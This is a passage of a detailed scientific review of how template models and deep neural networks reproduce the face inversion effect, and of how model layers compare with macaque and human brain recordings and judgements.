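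The two routes may also differ because a large template contains the arrangement of the features it covers, whereas a list of responses to tiny templates does not record their positions. Tan reasons that misaligning a composite would therefore change only the few C2 responses that depend on the join between the halves, and that sharp tuning could turn this small change into a large drop in the face units' responses. Riesenhuber and Wolff suggested in 2009 that their model might explain some aspects of the composite effect, but according to Tan they had not yet demonstrated this.

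One experiment would separate the explanations. Researchers would train three versions of a model with whole-face units above C2, using templates that cover 4%, 17% or 39% of the face and keeping the number of templates and their scale the same. They would then measure identification accuracy for upright and inverted faces at C2 and at the face units, using the same photographs.

If the inversion effect depends on template size, the loss at C2 should grow with size, and the layers above should add little. If it depends on position in the hierarchy, C2 should lose little at any template size. If it comes from close matching over a large area, small templates should produce the effect only at the face units, while large ones should produce it at both layers. Broadening the tuning of the face units should then weaken the effect there, even though their position in the hierarchy hasn't changed.

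Tan and Poggio varied only template size, and Farzmahdi and colleagues compared only layers, so neither study covers the whole design.

### Possible or actual

A common objection to these models is that they show only what could produce an effect. Jiang and colleagues fitted their model to the human data, and Tan and Poggio chose their templates with the composite effect in mind, so neither success proves that the brain works the same way. Tan makes this point about a rival model by Zhang and Cottrell, which could reproduce the development of children's face perception with either more training images or finer image detail. Matching the data therefore could not show which explanation was right.

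Jiang and colleagues replied, in effect, that they only needed to show a possible mechanism. *Explaining how the brain recognizes faces* quotes them calling their model a "computational counterexample" to theories that human face discrimination *necessarily* relies on face-specific processes. One working example is enough to refute a claim of necessity, so their reply is a good answer to anyone who treats the inversion effect as proof that the brain handles faces in a special way.

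This argument does not rule out the view, held on other evidence, that the brain has special processes for faces. That question remains open. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, published in March 2026, still calls it a central debate whether the monkey's object-recognition areas use specialised or general-purpose mechanisms. In both models the *operation* is general, but the units that produce the effect store only faces. A brain with a separate population of such units would have a face-specific system in one ordinary sense of the term.

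Tan and Poggio call their work a proof of principle and list predictions that could show whether the principle applies to the brain. One prediction is that many face neurons should reach their full response before the whole face is visible. They cite partial support from recordings in monkeys, where neurons in the middle face patches were tuned to at most four of seven face parts.

If large templates cause the inversion, composite and part-whole effects, people who show one effect strongly should tend to show the others strongly too. But the three effects correlated poorly in the experiment that *A featural account for own-face processing* cites. Noise may explain part of this, because each effect is a difference between two scores and contains the errors of both. Unless better measurements raise the correlations, a single cause for all three effects looks doubtful in people, even though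 one cause is enough to produce all three in the model.

Behrmann, Richler and colleagues (2015) argue that holistic processing probably does not depend on a single, unified template. It could come from an automatic habit of attention, or from an interaction between the features of a face and their arrangement. Tan and Poggio's model is consistent with the first claim, since it uses many partial templates. They disagree about attention, concluding that it may not be a root cause because they changed only template size. But their simulation sets attention by hand, dimming part of the picture by the same amount in every condition. This shows that the model can produce the composite effect without any change in attention, but people might still show the effect because they can't help attending to the whole of an aligned face.

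## Inversion tests in deep networks trained on faces and on objects

The designers of the template models chose which images the units stored and how closely a new image had to match. A deep network learns its own features from labelled photographs, so experimenters can change what it learns while keeping its design the same. They have found fairly consistently that inversion reduces performance more on faces than on other objects in networks trained to tell individual people apart. Networks trained only to sort objects into categories mostly lose about as much performance on both, with exceptions that depend on the task.

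### Thirty people and thirty cups

In 2022, Tian and colleagues compared two existing networks: VGG-Face, trained to identify 2,622 people, and AlexNet, trained to classify photographs into 1,000 object categories. They froze every layer except the last and retrained that layer to identify 30 new people and 30 individual cups, using 75 photographs of each. They then tested the networks on 50 new photographs of each person and cup, upright and inverted. Cups make a fair control because the networks had to distinguish individual cups, as they did individual people.

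VGG-Face has 16 layers and AlexNet has eight, so a difference in their results could come from their design. Tian and colleagues therefore added VGG-16, which has the same design as VGG-Face but was trained on objects, and a version of AlexNet trained on faces.

The last column of the table measures the strict inversion effect. It shows how much of the variation in accuracy left after removing the general effects of inversion and category is due to inversion affecting faces and cups differently. These shares are calculated from the published F statistics.

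| Network | First trained on | Accuracy on new upright pictures | Share due to the strict effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | Faces | 67.8% | 66% |
| AlexNet | Faces | 64.7% | 13% |
| AlexNet | Objects | 69.0% | 2% (not significant) |
| VGG-16 | Objects | 65.4% | 1% (not significant) |

Both face-trained networks showed the strict effect, and neither object-trained network did. The object-trained networks lost accuracy on inverted pictures, but not significantly more on faces than on cups. Their accuracy on upright pictures was high enough for a larger drop on faces to show. The object-trained AlexNet named 69% of the upright pictures correctly, while guessing would score under 2%. Even if it named every upright cup correctly, it must have named at least 38% of the upright faces correctly.

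Tian and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from training on faces and not from a particular network design. The table supports a role for training, but the effect was much weaker in the face-trained AlexNet than in VGG-Face, so the design may well affect its size. This difference could also be due to chance variation between trained networks, because the comparison includes only one network of each kind.

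### Are inverted faces represented as objects?

VGG-Face classed 83% of the inverted faces as cups, whereas the object-trained AlexNet classed 99.7% of them as faces, though it sometimes misidentified the person.

Tian and colleagues took the VGG-Face errors as support for the old idea that people process upright faces with a specialised system and inverted faces with the system for objects. Brain scans have not settled this. The fusiform face area responds more strongly to upright faces, and the lateral occipital cortex, an object area, to inverted ones, but each area responds to both, perhaps because the two interact. VGG-Face has no object system that could interfere. Tian and colleagues also mention a patient with impaired object recognition who recognised upright faces normally but had severe trouble with inverted ones.

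To see how VGG-Face represents the pictures, they averaged its responses to each person and each cup and correlated the averages. They did this in the last three layers, FC1, FC2 and FC3. ("FC" means fully connected: each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before.)

| Pair compared in VGG-Face | FC1 | FC2 | FC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two upright faces | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Two inverted faces | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
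| Two cups | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Inverted face and cup | 0.66 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Inverted face and upright face | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Upright face and cup | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.68 |

In FC1 and FC2, the representations of inverted faces are far more similar to those of cups than to those of upright faces. In FC3, the retrained output layer, they are somewhat closer to those of upright faces than to those of cups. Tian and colleagues describe all three layers as representing inverted faces more like objects, but this is true only of FC1 and FC2.

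Even in FC1 and FC2, similar responses to inverted faces and cups do not show that the network processes inverted faces as objects. VGG-Face had been trained only on faces until Tian and colleagues retrained its last layer. Its features distinguish upright faces from one another, and an image without an upright face may leave most of them inactive. Cups and inverted faces would then produce similar patterns because both lack the features of an upright face. This would also explain why the network misclassified inverted faces as cups. During retraining, that pattern occurred with cups and never with faces, so the last layer would learn to classify it as a cup.

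A control with other unfamiliar pictures would help decide between these readings. If houses, scrambled faces and patches of noise also correlated at around 0.6 with inverted faces, and the network also classed them as cups, then "represented as objects" would mean little more than "not represented as upright faces".

Similar responses can still carry information. The cups correlated at 0.94 in FC1, yet the retrained layer could tell many of them apart. Its overall accuracy was 67.8%, so it must have identified at least 36% of the cups correctly, even if it got every face right. Small differences between patterns could also be enough to identify inverted faces, whose patterns differ more than those of the cups. Testing this would require retraining the last layer on inverted faces. When Taubert and colleagues did the equivalent with monkey neurons, accuracy on inverted faces nearly matched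 accuracy on upright ones.

### Seeing faces and telling people apart

A face-trained network has seen many more faces than an object-trained one and has also had to distinguish individuals. Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, separated the effects of these two differences. They found an inversion effect in networks trained to recognise faces but not in networks trained to recognise objects. They then trained object networks to detect faces as well, giving them as much experience of faces as the face-recognition networks had. These networks still did not show the effect, so exposure to faces was not enough to produce it, and the networks had to learn to tell individuals apart.

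Something similar may be true of people. Guy and colleagues cite evidence that contact with faces from another age group improves recognition of those faces only if people have to identify them.

Dobs and colleagues also showed that the inversion effect does not require faces or training on upright images. A network trained to discriminate cars did worse with inverted cars, and networks trained on inverted faces did worse with upright ones. They concluded that the computations behind face recognition "may not be so special after all".

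The car result does not show whether the inversion effect in another category can be as large as it is for faces. Also in 2023, Yovel, Grosbard and Abudraham compared four kinds of training in *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption*. They took a VGG-16 network that had learned 500 kinds of inanimate object and retrained copies of the whole network to recognise objects, bird species, individual faces or individual birds.

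Within each comparison, the copies were trained on the same number of classes. One comparison used 260 classes, and the other used 30 because there were photographs of only 30 individual birds. Training included random rotations of up to 40 degrees, so the networks had some practice with tilted images. The test was to decide whether two new photographs showed the same class, based on how similar the responses to them were in the last hidden layer.

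The table gives the drop in AUC for each network on the kind of picture it was trained on. The drop is expressed as Cohen's d, which here compares it with the spread between batches of image pairs.

| Pictures | Judgement | 260 classes | 30 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Which person | 5.94 | 7.34 |
| Individual birds | Which bird | Not tested | 4.79 |
| Bird species | Which species | 2.67 | 2.93 |
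| Objects | Which kind of object | 2.53 | 1.84 |

The inversion effect was much larger for faces and individual birds than for species and objects. The drops for faces and individual birds did not differ significantly (p = 0.24). Networks trained from scratch on 1,000 classes also showed a larger drop for faces than for objects, so that result doesn't depend on starting from a network already trained on objects. The values of d are very large, largely because the batches differed so little from one another.

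These results fit findings on human experts. People who can recognise individual budgerigars show an inversion effect for them as large as the one for faces, while most studies of people who can name bird species or car types find a smaller effect than for faces. The effect in these networks was also largest when the task was to recognise individuals.

Each network showed an inversion effect only for the kind of picture it had learned. The face network, for instance, did no worse with inverted birds than with upright ones. The bird and face networks showed effects of similar size even though they were separate systems, so similar effects are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Yovel and colleagues use this to challenge an assumption that both sides of the debate about expertise had accepted. When dog judges or bird experts show an inversion effect as large as the one for faces, researchers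 usually infer that the experts use the same mechanism for dogs or birds as for faces.

These results are not evidence of separate mechanisms either, because Yovel and colleagues built in the separation by training each network for one domain. A single network that learned both individual birds and individual faces would be more like a human expert's brain, and it could develop shared or separate features. The lack of an inversion effect outside a network's own domain may also be partly a floor effect. If a face network can barely tell upright birds apart, inversion can't make its performance much worse.

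### How the effect grows with training

Guy and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied the amount of training data. They trained 1,224 VGG-16 networks on between 2 and 1,000 people, with between 1 and 300 photographs of each. For sets of up to 100 people, they trained 30 networks per combination, because the choice of photographs can matter a lot when there are few of them. All the training photographs showed upright faces of white adults.

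The main test used 3,506 pairs of photographs of people who were not in the training set. Yovel and colleagues instead used new photographs of people who were in the training set. The inversion effect in networks therefore occurs with both familiar and unfamiliar faces.

| Training photographs | AUC lost on white faces | AUC lost on Asian faces |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Tens | 0.006 | 0.006 |
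| Hundreds | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Thousands | 0.089 | 0.047 |
| Tens of thousands | 0.180 | 0.151 |

The loss from inversion grew because the networks got much better at matching upright faces, while their performance on inverted faces plateaued at a low level. Children's face recognition develops in much the same way.

The networks had never seen an Asian face in training, yet inversion came to hurt them on Asian faces too. With thousands of photographs, the loss was about half of the loss on white faces. With tens of thousands, it was more than four fifths. What the networks learned from upright white faces evidently carried over to other upright faces, and did so more fully with more training. (The white and Asian test faces came from different photo collections, so these fractions are rough.)

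Guy and colleagues also tested whether it matters more to see many people or many photographs of each person. They compared networks each trained on 10,000 photographs, from 50 people with 200 photographs each to 1,000 people with 10 each. Neither extreme had a clear advantage. The result is relevant to how infants learn, because recordings from head-mounted cameras show that babies see very few people in their first year but see each of them many times. The comparison includes only one network for each of the three larger sets of people, though, so it could have missed a small difference.

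The paper's title credits "experience alone", but this experience was learning to name people from labelled photographs. Dobs and colleagues' face-detection control suggests that the same photographs without the names would not have had this effect. The mixture of faces matters as well. In a 2025 experiment by Akbari and Dobs, cited by Guy and colleagues, training on both Asian and white faces greatly reduced the networks' other-race effect. By analogy, training on both upright and inverted faces should shrink the inversion effect.

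### Object networks that lose on faces

*Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict all this. It reports a strict inversion effect in five networks trained only on objects. The original training photographs contained no visible human faces because the collection's owners had blurred them.

The task explains much of the conflict. Zhao and colleagues retrained the last layer of each network to decide whether a picture showed a face or an object, not to identify the face. All five networks scored above 97% on new upright pictures from the collections used for retraining. The researchers then tested the networks on 300 other faces and 300 other objects. In the table, a negative loss means a network did better with inverted pictures, and the last column averages the two losses.

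| Network | Points lost on faces | Points lost on objects | Difference (strict effect) | Points lost overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 8.1 | −0.8 | 8.9 | 3.7 |
| VGG13 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| VGG16 | 5.0 | −1.9 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| ResNet101 | 7.6 | −3.1 | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| DenseNet169 | 7.7 | −3.8 | 11.6 | 2.0 |

The networks with the largest strict effects did noticeably better with inverted objects than with upright ones. With only two possible answers, this would be expected if inversion made a network more inclined to answer "object" whatever the picture showed. The network would then mistake more faces for objects and fewer objects for faces. Subtracting the loss for objects from the loss for faces adds these two shifts together and makes them look like a problem specific to faces. The networks' overall ability to tell faces from objects fell by only about 2 to 4 points.

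The result also fits oddly with human perception, since people can easily see that an upside-down photograph shows a face. *The face inversion effect or the face upright effect?* (2023) tested this more broadly, with seven object tasks and two face tasks that did not require people to distinguish members of one category. It found inversion effects in every task, but never a significantly larger one for faces. However, Jeon and colleagues found a larger loss for faces when people had to tell human faces from monkey faces, so the type of task may not fully explain when inversion affects faces more.

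Results on face detection itself still conflict, because the object-trained AlexNet of Tian and colleagues classed nearly every inverted face as a face. The difference probably comes from the non-face images used in each study. Tian and colleagues' network had to choose only between people and cups, and an upside-down face looks very little like a cup. Zhao and colleagues retrained their networks with objects from a collection of more than 200 categories, so those networks needed a stricter criterion for classing an image as a face.

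In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues removed animals from the original training photographs, in case the networks had learned about faces from dogs and cats. Most of the networks still showed an inversion effect. In a third, they retrained the last layer to name 1,000 people. The networks that had learned from the largest collection of objects averaged 34% correct, compared with 0.1% for guessing, so features learned from objects carry a good deal of information about identity. But this experiment used only upright faces, so it does not show whether inversion would hurt the naming of people more than the naming of individual objects. In the experiment with people and cups, inversion did not hurt the naming of people more.

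Two other studies measured how strongly a network's units respond, and their results conflict. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that face-selective units in untrained networks respond more weakly to inverted faces than to upright ones. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* reports no inversion effect in an AlexNet trained on photographs without faces. Because both studies measured only response strength, they provide little evidence about recognition.

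### Does the effect begin with the map in the visual cortex?

The networks described so far treat an image as a flat grid of equally sharp pixels. Garrison Cottrell's group at the University of California, San Diego, argues that such a grid is the wrong starting point, and that the inversion effect comes partly from the way the brain lays out the image. Gahl, Yuan and colleagues first proposed this explanation in 2020, in *The face inversion effect and the anatomical mapping from the visual field*.

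Each point in a picture has a distance r from the spot where the eye is looking and an angle θ around that spot. The primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive the image, arranges these points roughly by log r along one axis and θ along the other. Doubling the size of a face therefore adds log 2 to every point's position on the first axis, and rotating the face adds the angle of rotation to every position on the second. Either change shifts the image across the map without distorting it, and a convolutional network handles these shifts well because it applies the same filters everywhere.

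Angles are circular, but the cortex is a flat sheet with edges. In an invented example, a cortical map of angle runs from −90 to 270 degrees, with one eye at 30, the other at 150 and the nose at 260. Inverting the face adds 180 degrees to each, which changes the arrangement of the features but not how each one looks. The first eye moves to 210, while the other eye and the nose move past the top edge and reappear at the bottom, at −30 and 80. From bottom to top, the order was first eye, second eye, nose. It is now second eye, nose, first eye.

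This would explain why people can still use the features of an inverted face, since those features are not upside down on the map. Cottrell, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Explanation of the Inverted Face Effect*, find this ability puzzling because eyes and mouths, too, are nearly always seen upright. They also apply the idea to the Thatcher illusion, but less convincingly. If rotating a picture only slides it across the map, an eye that is upside down relative to its face stays that way, and should be just as noticeable when the whole face is inverted.

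*Visual Expertise Explains Image Inversion Effects* (Gahl, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) compares two versions of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. One version learned from ordinary photographs, and the other from photographs that were sharp at the centre, blurred towards the edges and remapped as in V1. For both, training began with four people, and the number roughly doubled every 40 passes through the data until it reached 128.

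Both networks lost a larger share of their accuracy to inversion as they learned to recognize more people. They lost the most on faces, less on houses and the least on objects that people see from many sides, the same order Yin found. Remapped networks that had learned car models or dog breeds lost about as large a share as those that had learned faces.

The remapping is not needed to produce an inversion effect, since the ordinary network shows the same order. The argument for the remapping depends on how much accuracy is lost. The ordinary network named about 4% of the inverted faces correctly. Cottrell, Kulkarni and Gahl (2025), in *An Anatomical Explanation of the Inverted Face Effect*, call such a loss "catastrophic" and unlike human behaviour. In the 2026 work, the remapped network recognised 50% of inverted familiar faces.

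However, 4% is a better score than it sounds, because the network chose among 128 people. If the evidence for each possible answer varies independently and by the same amount, an observer who is right 4% of the time with 128 choices would be right about 69% of the time with two. Yin's participants scored 64% on inverted faces in a two-choice test. If the remapped network also chose among 128 people, its 50% would be equivalent to about 97% with two choices. The comparison is rough, since Yin tested memory for new faces, but it gives no reason to think the remapped network is closer to human performance.

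The published comparison with Yin's data also uses the wrong denominator. Gahl and colleagues divided his participants' errors by 24, the number of pairs in a whole test, but only 12 of those pairs showed faces in a given orientation. With 12 as the denominator, people lost about 31% of their upright accuracy when faces were inverted, rather than 15%.

Gahl and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the remapped network relies on the arrangement of features. Ordinary networks are also sensitive to arrangement. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) moved the features of faces closer together or further apart, or replaced the eyes or mouth with someone else's. In both face-recognition networks they tested, changing the spacing altered the responses more than replacing the features did.

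More recent work from the same group suggests that the map alone is not enough to produce the inversion effect for unfamiliar faces. In *Re-Modeling the Inverted Face Effect for Unfamiliar Faces*, Cottrell and Kapoor (2025) gave the remapped network a memory test with faces it had not learned. They stored its responses to the study faces, with some noise added, and compared them with its responses at the test. The inversion effect disappeared because even inverted unfamiliar faces produced responses distinct enough to recognise, and the network made few errors in either orientation.

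To restore the effect, Cottrell and Kapoor turned the last hidden layer into an attractor network for upright faces, whose activity settles towards learned patterns. Inverted faces fit those patterns badly, so the settled responses matched less well. In this version, the loss on unfamiliar faces depends on a late stage that favours upright faces, much as in the template models.

A fairly simple control would test the map directly by joining its two edges, at −90 and 270 degrees, so that the filters run across them without a break. In slides titled *The Model 2.0*, Cottrell says the inversion effect arises because the cortex is not joined this way. If that is right, joining the edges should remove most of the effect and leave accuracy on upright faces about the same. The model would also need to account for the brain's two hemispheres, each of which maps only the opposite half of the visual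 field.

### Late layers, and only one kind of network

These experiments reveal a lot about which training produces an inversion effect but very little about where in a network it arises. Guy and colleagues measured only the last hidden layer, as did Yovel and colleagues. Gahl and colleagues measured the network's final answers, and so did Zhao and colleagues in their inversion tests. Tian and colleagues examined the last three of 16 layers.

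In VGG-Face, the average correlation between upright and inverted faces was already −0.04 in FC1, the fourteenth layer. The difference between orientations must therefore arise in FC1 or in the 13 convolutional layers before it. In the object-trained AlexNet, the same correlation was 0.86 in FC1, its first fully connected layer, so that network was still responding to the two orientations in much the same way.

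*Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* (2021) tested VGG-16 layer by layer using its index for the Thatcher illusion. A layer that only copied the brightness of each pixel would score zero, because turning both the normal and the altered face upside down doesn't change the distance between them. The index is therefore useful for finding the layer where orientation starts to matter, but it does not measure how well a layer can identify people.

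The same approach would work for identification. For each layer of VGG-Face and VGG-16, researchers could train one classifier on upright faces and another on inverted ones, and do the same for cups. The two scores together would show whether inversion removes identity information from a layer or only changes its form. Repeating this on the networks that Guy and colleagues trained would show whether the effect moves to earlier layers with more training.

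All the networks in these experiments are convolutional, which limits how far the results apply to current systems. A convolutional network processes small patches first and larger ones in later layers, so its early layers cannot combine information from an eye and a mouth. A vision transformer also divides the image into patches, but even its first layer can combine information from any of them. An effect that depends on the arrangement of a whole face could therefore appear in much earlier layers of a transformer.

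A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words, could fail to match two inverted faces because its visual features do not distinguish them, or because the part that produces the answer uses those features poorly. To tell these apart, a test would have to score the visual features separately from the answers, with upright and inverted faces and a control such as cups.

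## How well model layers match brain recordings and human judgements

An inversion test measures how much worse a layer performs when faces are upside down. It does not show whether the layer organizes faces the way people do, or the way some part of the brain does. Researchers usually test this with representational similarity analysis (RSA), and some have used the results to match layers to specific brain areas. Nearly all of this work uses upright faces, which limits what it can show about inversion.

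### Comparing two systems that have no units in common

A layer has thousands of units, a brain scan has voxels (small blocks of tissue), and people give ratings. No unit corresponds to a particular voxel or rating, so researchers can't compare the numbers directly. But all three give a degree of similarity for every pair of images, and RSA compares those:

1. Show the same images to the model and to the people or animals.
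2. For each pair of images, calculate how dissimilar the layer's two feature vectors are, often as 1 minus their correlation. With n images there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 24 images give 276.
3. Do the same for the other system. For a brain area, compare the patterns of activity across voxels or neurons. For judgements, use people's ratings of how different two faces look, or how far apart they place them on a screen.
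4. Correlate the two lists of dissimilarities.

Here is an invented example with four faces, A to D, in which inversion shrinks all of a layer's distances to a fifth.

| Pair | People's rating (1 to 10) | Layer distance, upright | Layer distance, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| C and D | 3 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| B and C | 6 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| B and D | 7 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| A and C | 8 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
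| A and D | 9 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

The rank correlation between the layer's distances and the ratings is 0.77 for both upright and inverted faces, because inversion doesn't change the order of the pairs. A layer can therefore show a large inversion effect in its distances and still match the same judgements equally well. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) detects inversion only if inversion changes which pairs are more alike than others.

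The correlation a model can reach depends on how consistent the human data are. People disagree about which faces look alike, so a model that gives one answer for everybody can't agree with all of them. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) calculate it as a range in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*. For the upper end, they average everyone's rankings and correlate the average with each person's own ranking. No single ranking could do better, but this score is slightly too high because each person's answers are part of the average. For the lower end, they predict each person's ranking from everyone else's. A model that scores within the range is about as good as the data can show.

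Inversion may also lower the noise ceiling. If people agree less about upside-down faces, even a perfect model will correlate less with their judgements. A drop in correlation is therefore evidence against a layer only if it is larger than the drop in the ceiling.

Carlin and Kriegeskorte's experiment shows how much a model's fit can depend on which human data it is compared with. For each participant, they generated 12 faces from a statistical model of three-dimensional face shape and texture, and showed each face from the left and from the right. Distances in that model correlated at 0.83 with people's judgements of similarity, but at 0.17 with activity patterns in the fusiform face area and 0.07 with those in early visual cortex. Noise could not fully explain the low correlations with brain activity, which were generally well below the highest that the noise would allow. Part of the problem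 is that each voxel averages over many neurons. The models that fitted best did so only after the researchers added a step that imitated this averaging, so a layer might fit a scan badly even if its units behaved just like the neurons.

### From view to identity in the monkey brain

The order of layers in the six-layer model, first view and then identity, is based on recordings reported by Freiwald and Tsao (2010) in *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*. Macaques have six face patches, areas of the temporal lobe that respond more to faces than to other objects. Freiwald and Tsao recorded neurons in four of them while the monkeys looked at 25 people from eight angles, including the back of the head. They grouped the two middle patches, ML and MF, because their results were so similar. The other two, AL and AM, lie further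 forward.

| Patch | Neurons affected by identity | Average delay of response | What the similarity matrix shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML and MF | 19% | 88 ms | Pictures from the same angle look alike |
| AL | 45% | 104 ms | Mirror-image angles look alike, such as left and right profiles, and identity carries over between some angles |
| AM | 73% | 124 ms | Pictures of the same person look alike from every angle except the back |

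The VSL resembles ML and MF, and Farzmahdi and colleagues intended the ISL as a model of AM, the most anterior patch. The recordings support this general order, but only weakly support treating the ISL and AM as equivalent. The model goes straight from view to identity, with no separate layer for the mirror-image stage in AL. The model's matrices also come from different photographs than the monkeys', so only their overall patterns can be compared, whereas RSA requires a pair-by-pair comparison.

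The model and the brain also differ in timing. In AL and AM, selectivity for identity kept increasing well after the average response had peaked. Freiwald and Tsao took this as a sign that signals travel back and forth within and between patches. The model passes each image up through its layers only once. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports that the code in inferotemporal cortex changes quickly, so a fixed layer might match a patch at one moment but not the next.

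Freiwald and Tsao tilted heads within the picture plane while recording from 57 neurons in AL, but only to map which head positions each neuron responded to most strongly. They did not test whether responses in the patches still distinguish people whose faces are upside down.

The recordings by Taubert and colleagues do address this for ML. Inversion weakened the neurons' responses and completely changed which faces they responded to most. Across neurons and faces, the correlation between responses to upright and inverted versions of a face was −0.02, compared with 0.38 between large and small versions. A classifier still did almost as well on inverted faces as on upright ones when trained on each, and Taubert and colleagues conclude that ML loses no information about identity. That conclusion is a little too strong for 57 neurons and 12 faces. When they repeated the upright classification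 1,000 times, the middle 90% of scores ran from about 31% to 46%, so they could have missed a loss of several percentage points.

*The impact of orientation filtering on face-selective neurons* also found weaker responses to inverted faces in 139 ML neurons, but only when the faces were intact. The neurons responded no more strongly to upright scrambled faces than to inverted ones, so the weakening depends on facial features and not just on an oval outline. This fits the VSL fairly well, since its units should also respond weakly to an inverted face. But the six-layer model shows its inversion effect at the ISL, and these recordings do not include AM.

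Macaques may also be the wrong animals for studying the inversion effect in people. Taubert and colleagues note that their result agrees with several earlier experiments in which macaques showed no inversion effect in their behaviour. If macaques recognise inverted faces about as well as upright ones, we would not expect recordings from any of their face patches to show where people's difficulty with inverted faces comes from.

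### The fusiform face area

The best-known link between the human brain and the inversion effect comes from an imaging experiment that Yovel and Kanwisher published in 2005. They measured how much worse each person was at recognising inverted faces and how much less each person's brain responded to them. *Face Inversion Reduces the Persistence of Global Form and Its Neural Correlates* reports that face recognition correlated with response strength in both the fusiform face area (FFA) and the occipital face area (OFA), which lies further back, but that larger drops in response accompanied larger drops in recognition only in the FFA. *What can individual differences reveal about face processing?* also reports that the two drops were associated only in the FFA.

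This is good evidence that the FFA is involved in the loss. It is weaker evidence that the OFA is not, because a significant correlation in one area and a non-significant one in another can easily differ by chance. It also doesn't show which model layer corresponds to the FFA, because the brain measure is the size of the response, which also falls at C2 when the templates are large and probably falls at both the VSL and the ISL.

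An adaptation experiment comes closer to what a layer does. In *Perceptual shape sensitivity to upright and inverted faces* (2010), Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues scanned 12 people as they viewed series of faces. The faces in a series were identical, morphed one third or two thirds of the way towards other people's faces, or entirely different. As in the imaging test of the shape-based model by Jiang and colleagues, a region's response recovers from adaptation when its neurons respond differently to the faces.

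With upright faces, the FFA's response recovered fully at a one-third morph. With inverted faces, it recovered significantly only at a two-thirds morph, and was still weaker than the response to entirely different faces. People's perception changed in a similar way. Outside the scanner, they noticed 90% of differences at a 35% morph when the faces were upright, but needed a 67% morph to do as well when the faces were inverted.

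The FFA's response and people's perception correlated at 0.82. This correlation used averages for each amount of morphing, so it is less impressive than the same correlation across individual people would be. Both measures rise as the faces become more different, so they would correlate fairly well even if inversion had affected only one of them. The change in the shape of the FFA's curve is better evidence than the correlation.

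Unlike the FFA, the object-selective lateral occipital area (LO) recovered at one third in both orientations, so it was sensitive to differences between inverted faces that people often missed. This is a bit like the contrast between C2 and the ISL, where inversion reduces the distances between different people's faces only in the ISL, the later layer. If people could use the information in LO freely, they should be better at telling inverted faces apart than they are.

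It is still too early to call the FFA the brain's ISL. The OFA showed a similar pattern, but it was too noisy to be significant, so the effect might begin earlier than the FFA. The size of the FFA's response is also hard to explain with models that have sharply tuned units. Such units should respond far less to inverted faces, yet in a separate scan the FFA's response was only about 13% lower for inverted faces than for upright ones, a difference that Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues describe as a trend. They suggest that each inverted face may activate more neurons, each of them less selective. Units in the template models have a fixed tuning width, so they don't behave this way. However, adaptation measures tuning only indirectly, and in some conditions it doesn't match the responses of single neurons.

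It is also unclear which human area corresponds to which monkey patch. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* (2025) describes two proposals. One pairs ML with the OFA and AL with the FFA, because one study found mirror-image responses in the FFA but not in the OFA. The other pairs ML and AL with the back and front parts of the FFA. *Representational geometry* cites a study that found mirror-image responses in many areas, including the OFA and an area that responds to places, which would undermine the first proposal. So even a layer that matched AM perfectly would have no agreed counterpart in the human brain.

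### Which layer agrees with people's judgements

The best-matching layer varies between studies that compare whole networks with human data. Jiahui, Feilong and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling naturalistic face processing in humans with deep convolutional neural networks*, ran 707 four-second video clips of unfamiliar people through three networks trained on faces and two trained on objects, and scanned 21 people as they watched the same clips. Another 39 people arranged the clips on a screen, about 59 at a time, placing similar-looking faces close together.

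The face-trained networks matched these arrangements best in their late-intermediate layers. In ArcFace, a widely used face-identification network, the best layer was the output of the 46th of 49 residual blocks. The best layers of the face- and object-trained networks together explained 27.5% of the variation in people's arrangements, compared with 5.4% for the final layers.

People had arranged the clips mainly by gender, then by age and ethnicity. The late-intermediate layers also separated the faces by these attributes, but the final layers largely didn't. This makes sense for layers trained to identify individuals, because many people share the same gender, age and ethnicity. The final layers' poor match with people's arrangements may therefore reflect the arrangement task more than a failure of the layers. To check, Jiahui and colleagues asked 100 other people to rate pairs of faces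 from groups with the same gender and ethnicity and similar ages. These ratings correlated only very weakly with the networks, which suggests that the networks and people also differ in how they tell individuals apart.

All the networks matched the brain poorly. In face-selective areas, the best ArcFace layer correlated with the brain data more than five times as strongly as the final layer, but no correlation reached 0.1. The noise ceiling in these areas, calculated as Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how reliable the averaged brain data are), averaged about 0.4. In standard test theory, a perfect model could reach the square root of that figure, about 0.63, so the true shortfall is probably larger. The order of the layers also did not follow the order of the brain's face areas. The scans were of people watching moving faces, so they may reflect movement, attention and social impressions that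 no network trained on still photographs would capture. The result is still evidence against pairing each layer with a single brain area.

The object-trained networks matched the brain scans about as well as the face-trained ones. But in most experiments, only networks trained to tell individuals apart show a strict inversion effect. How well a network matches these scans therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will show the effect.

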